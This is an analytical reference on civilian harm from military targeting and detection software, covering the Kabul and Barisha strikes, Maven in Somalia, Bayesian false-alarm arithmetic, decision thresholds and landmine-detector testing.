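Three days before the strike, a suicide bombing at the airport had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians. In a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021), its head, General Kenneth McKenzie, said commanders received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about further attacks in the 36 hours before the strike, some of them conflicting. One recurring warning was that ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of ISIS, would use a white Toyota Corolla. The strongest lead was a compound where ISIS-K planners supposedly worked, and as many as six Reaper drones watched it on the morning of the strike.

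Ahmadi's Corolla pulled up there at 8:52. The strike cell followed it from then on, and almost everything he did seemed to fit the warnings. The innocent explanations in the table come mostly from Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* and from McKenzie's account.

| What the strike cell saw | What it took this to mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
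| A white Corolla stops at the suspected compound | This is the car in the warnings | The Corolla is the most common car in Afghanistan |
| Someone hands over a computer bag | The airport bomber had used a computer bag | Ahmadi's boss gave him a laptop bag |
| The car makes several stops on an "erratic route" | The driver is trying to avoid surveillance | Ahmadi was working and giving other men lifts |
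| Men unload bags and jugs at another compound, as intelligence arrives that an ISIS-K leader is dropping off supplies | The intelligence seems to describe this car | The compound housed the charity's office |
| Men carefully load heavy containers into the boot | The containers hold explosives | They held water, because the supply at Ahmadi's home was unreliable |
| A man approaches the parked car | He is a co-conspirator | He was Ahmadi's cousin, a former contractor for the US military |
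| The missile causes an unexpectedly large fireball | The car was full of explosives | A propane tank behind the car probably ignited |

Common Dreams, summarizing the New York Times's findings, reports that the wording about the route comes from the released pages. According to the same pages, analysts judged one package to be explosives because of its "careful handling and size". People also handle a full water container carefully, because it is heavy and can spill.

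The drones tracked the same car, Ahmadi's, for eight hours, but it was the wrong one. In September 2021 McKenzie still thought the intelligence about the compound was very good, partly because someone launched rockets from there at the airport the day after the strike. Said was less sure by November, when he told reporters that the intelligence had probably been sound but that analysts had tied it to the wrong house and car, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*. American forces never found the Corolla that the warnings were about, Stars and Stripes reports.

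### Confirmation bias

Said named confirmation bias as one cause of the deaths, along with "execution errors" and breakdowns in communication. Confirmation bias is the habit of interpreting new information as support for what one already believes, without seriously considering other explanations. He gave the intelligence on the Corolla as an example. An analyst could take it as further proof that this was the right car, but "you can also interpret it as benign", he said.

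Likelihood ratios help explain why watching a car for a long time can make this worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds of a bomb in the car are 1 to 100 after the first stop. Analysts then see five ambiguous events, each as likely with an aid worker at the wheel as with a bomber. These events give no information about whether the car holds a bomb, so the odds should stay at 1 to 100. If the analysts assume each event is three times as likely with a bomber, they multiply the odds by three five times and get 243 to 100, or a 71% chance of a bomb.

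McKenzie stressed that "this was not a rushed strike", because the cell had watched the car for eight hours and checked what it saw against other intelligence. He also said that there had been no time to study the driver's "pattern of life", meaning his habits over days or weeks. Both statements can be true, because eight hours was long enough to collect many ambiguous signs but too short to discover that Ahmadi drove to the same office and carried water home on other days, which would have been real evidence in his favour. In The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike*, Micah Zenko, a political scientist who studies drone strikes, said that the earlier bombing had left everyone "primed to look for another car bomb" and that a short deadline then encouraged mental shortcuts.

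Said recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias, and Just Security mentions red-teaming, in which someone is assigned to argue against the team's conclusion. In Kabul, that person could have asked how many ordinary drivers load water containers into their cars in a city with water shortages. Zenko was sceptical because investigators had made similar recommendations after earlier strikes.

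The bias can continue after an attack. The strike cell reported the fireball as a secondary explosion, and officials cited it as proof that the car had held a bomb. Zenko argued that the military changed its account only because journalists and aid groups investigated. Without those investigations, the records might still list this Corolla as a destroyed car bomb.

### The children in the courtyard

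The strike cell fired at 4:53 p.m., two minutes after Ahmadi backed into a compound about three kilometres from the airport. McKenzie said the team chose that moment partly to protect civilians, because the car was stationary, and set the missile to explode inside it. But the car had stopped at a family home, and The Intercept reports that Ahmadi's children were running out to greet him.

The team believed only two men were present. When Said's investigators reviewed the video, they found a child visible two minutes before the launch. Said called the child "100% not obvious" and thought a viewer would have to be looking for one. According to Just Security, he told The New York Times that four adults and two children were visible by nine seconds before the launch.

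CIA analysts were also tracking the car by drone and saw children, possibly inside it, moments before impact, according to Common Dreams. The analysts were not in the same place as the strike cell, and their warning did not reach it in time. Said also found that the teams operating the military's surveillance aircraft could pass on what they noticed only through a secure chat.

### Which of these errors could software have prevented?

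In his published summary, Said attributed the mistaken assessment mainly to "interpretation of intelligence" and to the observed movements of the car and its occupants. He did not mention recognition software. The secret report may contain more, but nothing public suggests that software mislabelled anything in Kabul.

Software could most plausibly have helped by detecting the children. Maven once found a shepherd on video much faster than an analyst had, so a detector for people might have flagged someone in the courtyard. The people there would have been harder to detect than the shepherd, though. McKenzie described them as a few partly obscured forms that were briefly visible. A threshold low enough to catch them would probably also produce alerts for shadows and laundry, and the strike cell would have had two minutes at most to take the right alert seriously.

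A simple map might have helped as much as image recognition. The strike cell apparently did not know that one of Ahmadi's stops was the office of an American charity. A program that compared each stop with a list of aid offices could have flagged the office by mid-morning, provided that the list included it.

The main error was to believe that the white saloon was the one in the warnings and that the jugs held explosives. A detector would not have prevented this, because it would have correctly labelled the car a white saloon and the jugs containers. A program trained on the judgements of analysts who thought the same way would have repeated the error.

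Software might also have led to more errors like this one. McKenzie said his forces followed other people that day, but less closely because they had limited resources. A program that tracks every white Corolla would remove that limit. It might have found the car that was the real threat, but it would also have recorded many more innocent drivers collecting bags, making odd detours and loading heavy things into their cars. But someone could have used the same program to count the white Corollas on the road that morning, since a match would mean little if there were many of them.

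### The van at Barisha

Recognition software reportedly played a part in an earlier strike. On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the hideout of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the founder of ISIS, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most surveillance was trained on the compound. According to Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, an investigation for The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Manson's book.

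The vehicle was a van with three men in it. Two cousins, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died. Barakat Ahmad Barakat lost his right hand, and surgeons later amputated part of the arm. He says that the three had finished work at an olive press and that his friends were driving him home, unaware of the raid.

NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) gives a timeline based on a confidential 2020 Pentagon report that NPR obtained by suing. At 11:26 p.m. the van approached a junction where US forces had just fought armed men. It turned towards the compound, with American troops about 344 metres ahead, and drove 165 metres without any response from them. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots across the road, 15 to 20 metres in front of the van. The van kept going, and the aircraft hit it.

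NPR calculated that the driver, travelling at 15 miles an hour (24 kilometres an hour) on an unlit road, had two or three seconds to react. At that speed, the van would have taken about 27 seconds to cover the remaining 180 metres or so to the troops. A large bomb can kill well before it reaches its target, so the troops had less time than that to decide. But most of that time had passed before anyone fired a warning shot, and the van's failure to stop was then taken as the evidence of hostility.

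The US military has defended the strike. McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said a few days later that the van "displayed hostile intent, came toward us, and it was destroyed". Central Command maintained that the men were enemy combatants who had ignored warnings, and called its response an "appropriate, necessary and proportionately scaled use of force". It found the claims of civilian casualties "not credible" and did not open a full investigation.

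Several parts of the military's case weakened later. A defence official had initially said that the van fired at helicopters, but an official wrote in a 2020 email that there had been no shooting from it. A pilot had taken secondary explosions as a sign of weapons on board, much as the strike cell later did in Kabul, but the Pentagon could not establish in its report what had exploded. Barakat was apparently never contacted for it. An analyst recommended a short secret annex explaining why the men counted as combatants, if the intelligence supported it, but Central Command found no record that anyone wrote one.

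None of this proves who the men were. The evidence that they were civilians includes Barakat's own account, statements by relatives, and receipts showing that he had transported olives in the days before. NPR's *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians* (2024) reported that Central Command had opened a second review to settle the question. Shabibi says that the military never released the results.

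If the account of Maven's role is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle that people had overlooked, and anyone scoring it would count Barisha as a hit. If the van had held a bomb, the same detection might have saved the soldiers' lives. The dispute is about the judgement that the van was a threat, which seems to have depended on the van's location, its direction and how the driver reacted to a few seconds of warning.

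### Somalia before and after Maven

Two cases cannot show whether Maven made strikes more or less dangerous for civilians overall. Shabibi looked for a broader pattern in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017 at an airbase used by US special forces. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in the country since 2007. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the investigation's figures for the two years on either side of Maven's arrival. Dividing those figures gives the last row.

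| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reports of dead or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but strikes also more than doubled. If each strike had killed as many civilians as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The increase in strikes therefore explains about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike explains the other 19.

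Even the change in risk per strike is uncertain. The fractions in the table correspond to roughly 9 of the 64 earlier strikes and 31 or a few more of the 153 later ones. If the underlying risk had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap that wide, in either direction, about one time in four.

The rules of engagement also changed in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, when President Donald Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". The Intercept (2020) explained that this removed the requirement of near certainty for strikes there. That requirement had covered both the presence of the target and the safety of civilians, so dropping it could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths in each one. Shabibi's article itself mentions the rule change, along with approval of strikes at lower levels of command and greater use of private contractors.

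The timing suggests that the rules explain much of the rise in strikes. Trump ordered at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia during his first year as president, more than triple the previous year's total (Purkiss, 2018). Maven was in Somalia for only the last few weeks of that year. Strike numbers have since fallen and risen again with changes of president. Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026) counts 48 US strikes in Somalia during Joe Biden's whole term and at least 207 in the first year and a half of Trump's second. The Pentagon had Maven throughout Biden's term and used it for the war in Ukraine.

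Maven could still have contributed to the increase in strikes, because it was meant to find more targets and shorten the time between finding and striking them. If it did, attributing the increase to policy alone would miss the software's main effect. However, according to Kraus's review of Manson's book, the special forces who first received Maven in Somalia disconnected it, so it probably had no large effect in the first weeks.

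The underlying counts are disputed too. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several forces operate in Somalia and that broad criteria can attribute other countries' strikes to the United States. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates, from the better-supported reports, that American forces killed 91 to 167 civilians in the whole campaign. The two periods in the table add up to 104, more than the lower figure, so the Maven analysis probably includes weaker reports or later revisions. American forces have confirmed only five civilian deaths, a count that would leave almost no harm for software to have increased or reduced.

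To separate the software's effect from that of the rules, researchers would need to compare strikes made with and without Maven under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Shabibi's article concedes that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. The figures from Somalia are therefore compatible with Maven having increased civilian deaths, reduced them, or had no effect.

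### The case that AI reduces harm

Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to deterring wars and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Its spokesperson said the US military could now win wars in a more "responsible, precise" way. The published reply includes no figures on civilian harm.

A better argument is that people miss things on video, as they missed the child in Kabul, and a program that monitors the whole picture without tiring could warn a crew that someone is walking into the blast area. This would save lives only if the alert reached the person who decides in time to act on it, and if commanders used the time the software saves to check targets and not only to attack more of them. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but the Somali data could not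 have shown a modest benefit, because the rules became looser at the same time.

The comparison may be even harder for recent wars. Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a Foreign Policy In Focus commentary. That leaves hardly any strikes without Maven to compare them with.

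## How many alarms are false, and where should the threshold be set?

Most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it rarely mistakes a harmless object for a threat. Mines and car bombs are very rare among the things a drone photographs, so false alarms from even a small percentage of the harmless objects can easily outnumber the real threats. Bayes' rule can be used to calculate the share of alarms that are real. With an estimate of the harm each kind of error does, one can also work out how likely a threat must be before it is worth acting on.

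### Bayes' rule

Suppose software examines N objects, and a share p of them are threats. Its recall is r, and its false-alarm rate, as a share of harmless objects, is f. Of the Np threats, the software reports Npr. Of the N(1 − p) harmless objects, it reports N(1 − p)f. Dividing one result by the other gives

real threats reported / false alarms = p / (1 − p) × r / f

The first fraction on the right is the odds of a threat before the software gives its result. The second is the likelihood ratio, which also measures the strength of a sign such as a low-riding chassis. In words, the rule is

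odds after an alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. Odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, give a probability of 0.25 / 1.25, or 20%. The software's precision is the probability that an alarm is real.

A manufacturer can measure r and f in a trial, though both may get worse on unfamiliar ground. But it cannot calculate the precision without knowing p, which depends on where the customer flies the drone.

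### Mines in a 25-hectare field

In an invented example, a team divides 25 hectares into 250,000 tiles, each one metre square, and 75 of the tiles contain one mine each. The software detects 90% of the mines (its recall) and raises false alarms on 0.1% of the harmless tiles.

The software finds about 68 of the mines and misses seven or eight. It also raises false alarms on one in 1,000 harmless tiles, or about 250 in total, so its precision is about 21% and almost four in five of its alarms are false. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The odds that a tile holds a mine start at 1 to 3,332, and an alarm multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of 900 (90% / 0.1%), which raises them to about 1 to 3.7.

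The example has three mines per hectare, and real densities vary enormously. In 2024, deminers in Cambodia cleared 80.44 square kilometres and destroyed 10,534 anti-personnel mines, 2,902 of them in spot tasks, according to Mine Action Review's *Cambodia Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025). Leaving out the spot tasks, that is just under one mine per hectare. At the other extreme, a demining charity, the HALO Trust, found 8,317 mines in 86 hectares between 2006 and 2008, or 96 per hectare. That figure comes from *HSTAMIDS Long Term Operational Evaluations*, a presentation on an American handheld detector. The same imaginary software would give very different results at these densities:

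| Mines per hectare | Mines in 25 hectares | Mines found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 22 or 23 | 250 | 8% |
| 3 | 75 | 67 or 68 | 250 | 21% |
| 96 | 2,400 | 2,160 | 248 | 90% |

A team that had worked only in the most densely mined field would wrongly trust the software's alarms in the other fields, and in a field with no mines, every alarm would be false.

### What deminers dig up

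People who search for buried mines by hand get far more false alarms than the ten per hectare in the example. The table shows how many signals their detectors gave for each real mine or explosive item.

| Place and period | Equipment | Signals per real item | Share of signals that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambodia, 1992–98 | Metal detectors | about 2,200 | 0.045% |
| Angola, reported in 2024 | Metal detectors | 136 | 0.7% |
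| Cambodia, Sri Lanka and Kosovo, 2006–21 | Metal detector in a two-sensor device | 588 | 0.17% |
| Cambodia, Sri Lanka and Kosovo, 2006–21 | The same device after a radar check | 32 | 3.1% |

The oldest figure comes from a RAND press release, *$50 Million Effort Needed to Speed Removal of Deadly Landmines* (2003), which says only 90,000 of 200 million detected items were anti-personnel mines or explosives. The Angolan average is from HALO Trust's *Game-Changing Mine Detector Could Speed Up Landmine Clearance by 30 Per Cent* (2024). Norwegian People's Aid's *New technology could dramatically speed up landmine clearance* also reports more than 100 signals per mine in some places. The last two rows come from *The Detection Problem* (Evans, Temple and Nelson, 2024), a history of attempts to find hidden explosives. It also describes ground so full of metal fragments that deminers put the detector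 aside and dig up all the topsoil, typically to a depth of 13 to 20 centimetres.

Digging is a large part of demining. HALO's teams made more than six million excavations by hand in 2024, and most demining accidents happen during excavation, according to HALO Trust's *Harnessing technology*. Rabie and Basto report that most deminer deaths recorded in an international accident database between 1977 and 2024 occurred while deminers were investigating signals by hand.

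False alarms may contribute to these deaths indirectly. RAND notes that the arduous work causes fatigue, which often leads to mistakes, so thousands of harmless signals may make a deminer less careful when one is a real mine. Missed mines were also the second leading cause of injury among deminers, accounting for more than a quarter of accidents.

### High scores and poor precision

In a 2026 hyperspectral benchmark, Lekhak and colleagues tested four standard programs on an image of the Oklahoma test field in which only 248 of 5,901,005 pixels show a PFM-1 mine. One program, the matched filter, compares each pixel's spectrum with the mine's and allows for the usual variation in the background. Its area under the curve (AUC) of recall against false-alarm rate was 0.994 out of 1.

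An AUC of 0.994 means that a randomly chosen mine pixel has a 99.4% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen background pixel. But there were 5.9 million background pixels, so on average about 35,000 of them (0.6%) scored higher than a given mine pixel. The program's average precision, which does account for false alarms among the top-scoring pixels, was only 0.043.

The benchmark also includes a version of the image cropped to the area around the PFM-1s. Cropping removed about nine-tenths of the background, including survey markers that had set off some of the largest false alarms. The matched filter's average precision rose to 0.523, while its AUC stayed at 0.994. A survey team could mask its own markers, but it would already need to know where the mines were to crop an image this way.

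A deminer would care more about the number of places to check. *Human-in-the-Loop Signature Bootstrapping for UAV Hyperspectral PFM-1 Mine Detection* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and Ientilucci, 2026) estimates this number for the same image. Each program proposed six spots at a time, and a simulated reviewer checked them. Whenever the reviewer confirmed a mine, the program updated its reference to the spectra of the confirmed mines in the image. The last column of the table gives the number of checks needed to find all seven mines.

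| Program | AUC, full image | Average precision, full image | Spots checked to find all seven mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral angle | 0.718 | 0.128 | 2,897 |
| Matched filter | 0.994 | 0.043 | 38 |
| Constrained energy minimisation | 0.995 | 0.226 | 22 |
| Adaptive coherence estimator | 0.998 | 0.163 | 9 |

Average precision can mislead as well. The spectral angle method had three times the average precision of the matched filter but needed about 76 times as many checks to find all seven mines. It gave some mines very high scores and found six within 36 checks, but it ranked the seventh below thousands of harmless spots.

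The exact counts mean little because they come from one image with only seven mines. The simulated reviewer also never made a mistake and stopped as soon as all seven were found. A real reviewer would not know that there were seven, and might reasonably have stopped after 36 checks, having found six.

### One bomb among 50,000 vehicles

Car bombs are usually rarer still. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50,000 vehicles enter a city and one carries a bomb. The software has a recall of 95% and falsely flags 1% of harmless vehicles.

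These assumptions are generous. Evans and colleagues cite a detection rate of about 50% before detonation for hidden roadside bombs in Afghanistan, even after the United States had spent billions of dollars on the problem.

The software will probably flag the bomb, but it will also flag about 500 harmless vehicles. The likelihood ratio is 95, so an alarm raises the odds that a vehicle carries a bomb from 1:49,999 to about 1:526, which is a chance of about 0.2%. Even 100% recall would leave that chance at about 0.2%. For half of the alarms to be real, the software would have to flag no more than about one in 53,000 harmless vehicles.

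Intelligence can be stronger evidence than the software's alarm. If a reliable tip narrows the search to 200 vehicles, one of which has the bomb, the odds that a given vehicle has it start at 1 to 199. The same alarm raises them to 95 to 199, or a probability of about 32%. The tip has multiplied the odds by about 251, and the alarm by 95.

A wrong tip can therefore do great damage. If none of the 200 vehicles has a bomb, the software still has an 87% chance of flagging at least one. A commander who trusts the tip will then believe that a harmless vehicle has a 32% chance of carrying a bomb, while the real car bomb, if there is one, is somewhere else. In Kabul, analysts apparently linked a valid warning to the wrong house and car.

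The calculation should include the tip's reliability. If the tip has a 50% chance of being right, each of the 200 vehicles starts with a 1 in 400 chance of carrying the bomb, and an alarm raises this to about 19%. If the tip has a 10% chance of being right, an alarm raises it only to about 5%.

### When a second look helps

In the search without a tip, a flagged vehicle has a 0.2% chance of carrying a bomb. A second check with the same recall and false-alarm rate multiplies the odds by 95 again if it is independent of the first, so a vehicle that both checks flag has about a 15% chance of carrying a bomb. Requiring both flags also misses more bombs, since the chance that both checks flag a real bomb is 95% × 95%, or about 90%.

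Independence here means that a harmless vehicle which has set off one false alarm is no more likely than any other harmless vehicle to set off another. Suppose the software flags a van because it rides low under a load of cement. If a second drone photographs the same van, it will still ride low, and the software will flag it again. The likelihood ratio for the second check has to take the first into account:

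chance that a bomb already flagged once is flagged again / chance that a harmless vehicle already flagged once is flagged again

For the van, the chance of a second alarm is close to 1 whether or not there is a bomb. The second alarm therefore multiplies the odds of a bomb by about 1, and the probability stays at 0.2%. If only half of the false alarms recur, the second alarm multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.5, or 1.9, and the probability rises to 0.4%. An analyst who assumed the two alarms were independent would report 15%. People can easily make the same mistake with two analysts who watch the same video, or two informants who heard the same rumour.

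Demining provides real-world evidence on checking a detection a second time. In the two-sensor device that Evans and colleagues describe, the radar rejected about 95% of the metal detector's 33.4 million signals. Deminers investigated the remaining 1.8 million and found 56,907 mines. Evans and colleagues do not report how many mines the radar rejected. It multiplied the odds that a signal came from a mine by about 19 if it rejected none, and by less if it rejected any.

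The radar helps because it responds to a different property. A bottle top and a mine may both contain metal, but they differ in size and in how they reflect radio waves. *Alternatives for Landmine Detection* (Gibson and Lockwood, 2003), the study behind RAND's press release, recommended developing a system that combines several sensors. In the release, Lockwood added that the sensors should have "distinct false alarm triggers".

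The benefit of the second look also varies. In *HSTAMIDS Long Term Operational Evaluations*, which appears to cover an earlier part of the same programme, the radar dismissed 95% of the signals for HALO but only 81% for MAG. About 8% of the signals that HALO's device classed as mines were mines, compared with 4% for MAG. Assuming again that the radar dismissed no mines, it multiplied the odds that a signal was a mine by about 22 for HALO and by less than 6 for MAG. Differences in soil, type of scrap or operator training could explain this gap, so a result from one programme may not apply to another.

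A sensor that responds to explosive should share fewer false alarms with a metal detector than radar does, because most scrap contains no explosive. The HALO Trust has tried one in Angola, made by the Australian company MRead, to double-check signals before deminers dig. Physics World reports that it almost eliminated false alarms, and HALO expects clearance to become at least 30% faster. That gain is modest compared with the drop in false alarms, perhaps because each check takes time and deminers still have to cut vegetation and sweep the ground.

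### How likely must a threat be before anyone acts?

The probability needed to justify acting on an alarm depends on the action. A 20% chance is enough reason to dig carefully for a possible mine, but a poor reason to kill the driver of a possible car bomb.

Let F be the cost of acting on a false alarm and M the cost of failing to act on a real threat. If p is now the probability of a threat after all the evidence, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and doing nothing has an expected cost of pM. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p)F is less than pM, which is the same as

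p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold for acting should be a 1% probability that the object is a bomb or mine. If the two errors are equally harmful, it should be 50%. The table applies this rule to three decisions, using invented values for the harm of each error.

| Decision | Cost of a false alarm (F) | Cost of a miss (M) | Act if the probability exceeds |
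|---|---|---|---|
| Mark a spot for inspection | 1 needless excavation | As bad as 1,000 needless excavations | 0.1% |
| Stop a car | 0.001 deaths | 20 deaths | 0.005% |
| Fire on a car | 4 deaths | 20 deaths | 17% |

Marking a spot is easy to justify because a flagged tile in the 25-hectare field has a 21% chance of holding a mine, about 200 times the threshold. By investigating signals with a 0.045% chance of being real, the deminers in Cambodia in effect treated a missed mine as at least 2,200 times as bad as a needless excavation.

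According to Evans and colleagues, one deminer looking for low-metal mines in sandy soil can search 25 square metres a day. At that rate, one deminer could search the 317 or so flagged tiles in about 13 days, not counting the time needed to clear safe lanes to them. Searching the unflagged tiles would take almost 10,000 days and find seven or eight mines, or about 1,300 days per mine.

Even very weak evidence can be useful if the response to it is mild, such as stopping a car. The table's threshold for stopping cars is 0.005%, assuming that one stop in 1,000 ends with soldiers killing an innocent driver and that a stop always prevents the bombing. The chance that a vehicle carries a bomb is 0.2% if it has been flagged and 0.002% for vehicles in general, so soldiers should stop the flagged vehicles and let the others through. Stopping the roughly 500 flagged vehicles would lead to 0.5 deaths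 on average and save 19 lives, while stopping all 50,000 would lead to 50 deaths and save 20 lives.

Firing needs much stronger evidence. A flagged vehicle with a 0.2% chance of holding a bomb falls far below the 17% threshold for firing. A fully reliable tip raises the probability to 32%, above the threshold, but a tip with a 10% chance of being right raises it only to 5%. Whether to fire would then depend mostly on how far the crew trusts the informant.

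By the same rule, lowering a detector's own threshold is worthwhile as long as it adds fewer than M / F false alarms for each extra threat found. In the invented survey at the start of this reference, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 added nine false alarms for each extra mine, which is worthwhile if missing a mine is more than nine times as bad as a needless check. Finding the last PFM-1 with the spectral angle method took more than 2,800 extra checks. The decision doesn't depend on the average precision of all the alarms, because lowering the threshold adds only the least convincing ones.

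### What the rule leaves out

The rule compares acting with doing nothing, but there are usually other options. Suppose soldiers can block the road and hold a car well away from the crowd. A bomb would then kill five people, not 20, and a harmless driver would lose only some time. Suppose also that firing at a real bomb sets it off and kills two passers-by. At a 32% probability, the expected deaths are:

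- doing nothing: 0.32 × 20 = 6.4
- firing: 0.68 × 4 + 0.32 × 2 = 3.4
- blocking the road: 0.32 × 5 = 1.6

When the probability of a car bomb is between about 18% and 57%, firing has a lower expected loss than doing nothing but a higher one than setting up a roadblock. Firing is the best of the three options only above about 57%. A commander who considers only whether to fire may therefore kill people who would have survived with a roadblock.

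A crew can also wait, and how much that helps depends on what it can learn in the meantime. Watching the same low-riding van for ten more minutes adds almost nothing, but a phone call to the driver's employer might establish whether the van is a threat. The driver's reaction to a warning can also be evidence, though a driver who does not understand the warning may react in the same way as an attacker.

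The person who sets the threshold may also suffer the consequences of only one kind of error. An officer at a base will hear about a bomb that got through, while a strike on a false alarm harms a family in another town. If nobody investigates the strike, the officer may never learn that it was an error and will go on treating F as smaller than it is.

A deeper objection is that deaths cannot be put on one scale. At a 32% probability and with no other option, the rule is to fire, although about two times in three the missile would kill four harmless people. Many people think that killing an innocent family is worse than failing to prevent the same number of deaths. If each death from a mistaken strike counts ten times as much, F rises to 40 and the threshold to 67%. But if the bomb threatened 1,000 people, the threshold would fall to about 4%. No fixed value of F can represent the belief that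 it is wrong to fire on people who are probably harmless, however many others are at risk.

Defenders of the arithmetic can reply that crews implicitly weigh misses against false alarms even when nobody states how bad each one is. A crew that fires whenever it is 30% sure of a bomb is treating a miss as at least 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. Writing that ratio down lets other people challenge it.

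This reply is a good reason to do the calculation, but it does not show that a favourable result makes an attack right. The rule is more useful for rejecting attacks, because some fail it even if all deaths count equally. For example, firing on every vehicle the software flagged among the 50,000 would kill about 2,000 innocent people to stop a bomb that would have killed 20.

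## What testing would show that a detector can be relied on?

A detector that misses one mine in ten would still find every mine in a test field of 27 about once in 17 attempts. A convincing test needs many more mines, on ground that resembles the places where people will use the detector.

### What a perfect score proves

If a detector misses each mine with probability m, and the misses are unrelated, its chance of finding all n mines in a test is (1 − m)ⁿ. A perfect score is evidence against any miss rate that would rarely produce one. At the usual 95% confidence, "rarely" means less than 5% of the time, so the highest miss rate that a perfect score leaves open satisfies

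(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small m, the natural logarithm of 1 − m is about −m, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Taking logarithms of both sides therefore gives a shortcut:

m ≈ 3 / n

For 27 mines, the exact formula gives 10.5%. The detector may be much better than that, but this test can't show it. The table gives the highest plausible miss rate after tests of different sizes.

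| Mines in the test | No misses | One miss |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 35% | 52% |
| 27 | 10.5% | 16.4% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 750 | 0.4% | 0.6% |

To show that a detector misses fewer than one mine in 250 (0.4%), testers need to try it on about 750 mines with no misses, or nearly 1,200 with one miss. To show this for a particular type of mine, they need that many mines of that type. If only 30 of the 750 are PMN-2s, the detector could find all 30 and still have a miss rate as high as 9.5% for PMN-2s.

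Small tests measure poor detectors just as imprecisely. Yvinec, in *Testing and Evaluating Results of Research in Mine Action*, draws on trials at Belgium's Royal Military Academy and gives the example of a detector that finds two of ten targets. Its true detection rate could be anywhere from 3% to 56%.

### Many images of few mines

Photographing each of the 27 mines 100 times would add little evidence about how well the software finds other mines. All 100 images of a mine show the same casing, soil and grass, so software that finds the mine in one will probably find it in the others. The shortcut works only if misses are unrelated. If the software found the mine in all 2,700 images, the shortcut would put the miss rate below about 0.1%, but the test wouldn't support that figure.

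Statisticians measure this overlap with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if results for the same mine are no more alike than results for different mines, and 1 if one image of a mine settles the result for all the others. With k images of each mine, N images are worth roughly

N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

separate trials. If ρ is 0.5, the 2,700 images are worth about 53 trials, and if ρ is 1, they are worth 27.

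The same problem arises with sites, because 750 mines in one field share the same soil, season and climate. A detector that works at ten randomly chosen sites could still fail at up to 26% of other sites, by the same formula with n = 10. The detectors that Lekhak and colleagues trained on Italian images, for example, did much worse in the United States.

### A field that resembles a minefield

*Humanitarian Mine Action* (2003), a protocol for metal detectors from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), is the closest thing to an international standard for such tests. It says it is not an official standard, but Yvinec notes that it is now available alongside IMAS. The table compares the protocol's blind trials with what a drone detector would need.

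| | CEN's blind trials | A sound test of a drone detector |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | At least 28 in each soil, with seven identical ones at each depth used | Hundreds, with separate results for each type and depth |
| Ground | Local soil, with vegetation cut short and other metal removed | Several sites absent from the training data, with their usual plants and scrap |
| Burial | Testers rake away visible clues | Mines lie in place for weeks or months |
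| People | Three to six operators who don't know where the targets are | Pilots, analysts and developers who don't know either |
| Sensitivity | As high as the soil allows without alarms | A threshold fixed before the flight |
| False alarms | Number and position | Number per hectare, mostly on ground without mines |

Each operator covers CEN's lanes at least twice with each detector. The repeated passes help separate the operator's skill from the detector's performance, but they don't increase the number of mines in the test. A detector that finds all seven targets of one mine type at one depth could still have a miss rate of 35% for that type and depth.

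The clean lanes suit the protocol, which tests whether a device detects metal. Any metal object therefore counts as a correct detection. A drone detector has to distinguish mines from tins and stones, so removing the tins would make its test far too easy. CEN lists tests with clutter, thicker vegetation and rougher ground only as optional.

Test mines should be buried long before a trial because fresh digging can reveal them, as it probably did in the UNDP trial in Ukraine. Radar can also respond to disturbed soil, as Yvinec points out, so a test needs empty holes that were dug and refilled when the mines were buried. After the trial, Crowther and Shepel called for a permanent or semi-permanent testing facility. Ukraine opened a demining test centre in June 2025, according to Ukrinform's *Legend and Zmiy*. At a two-day exhibition there later that month, participants tried out 12 pieces of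 equipment, UNDP (2025) reports. Two days is too short to test reliability, but mines at a permanent site can stay in the ground through several seasons. The organisers would have to move some of them between trials, or returning teams would learn where they are.

False alarms are easier to measure than misses. If software raises 20 false alarms over five hectares without mines, the measured rate is four per hectare and the true rate is probably between 2.4 and 6.2, which is precise enough to plan the digging.

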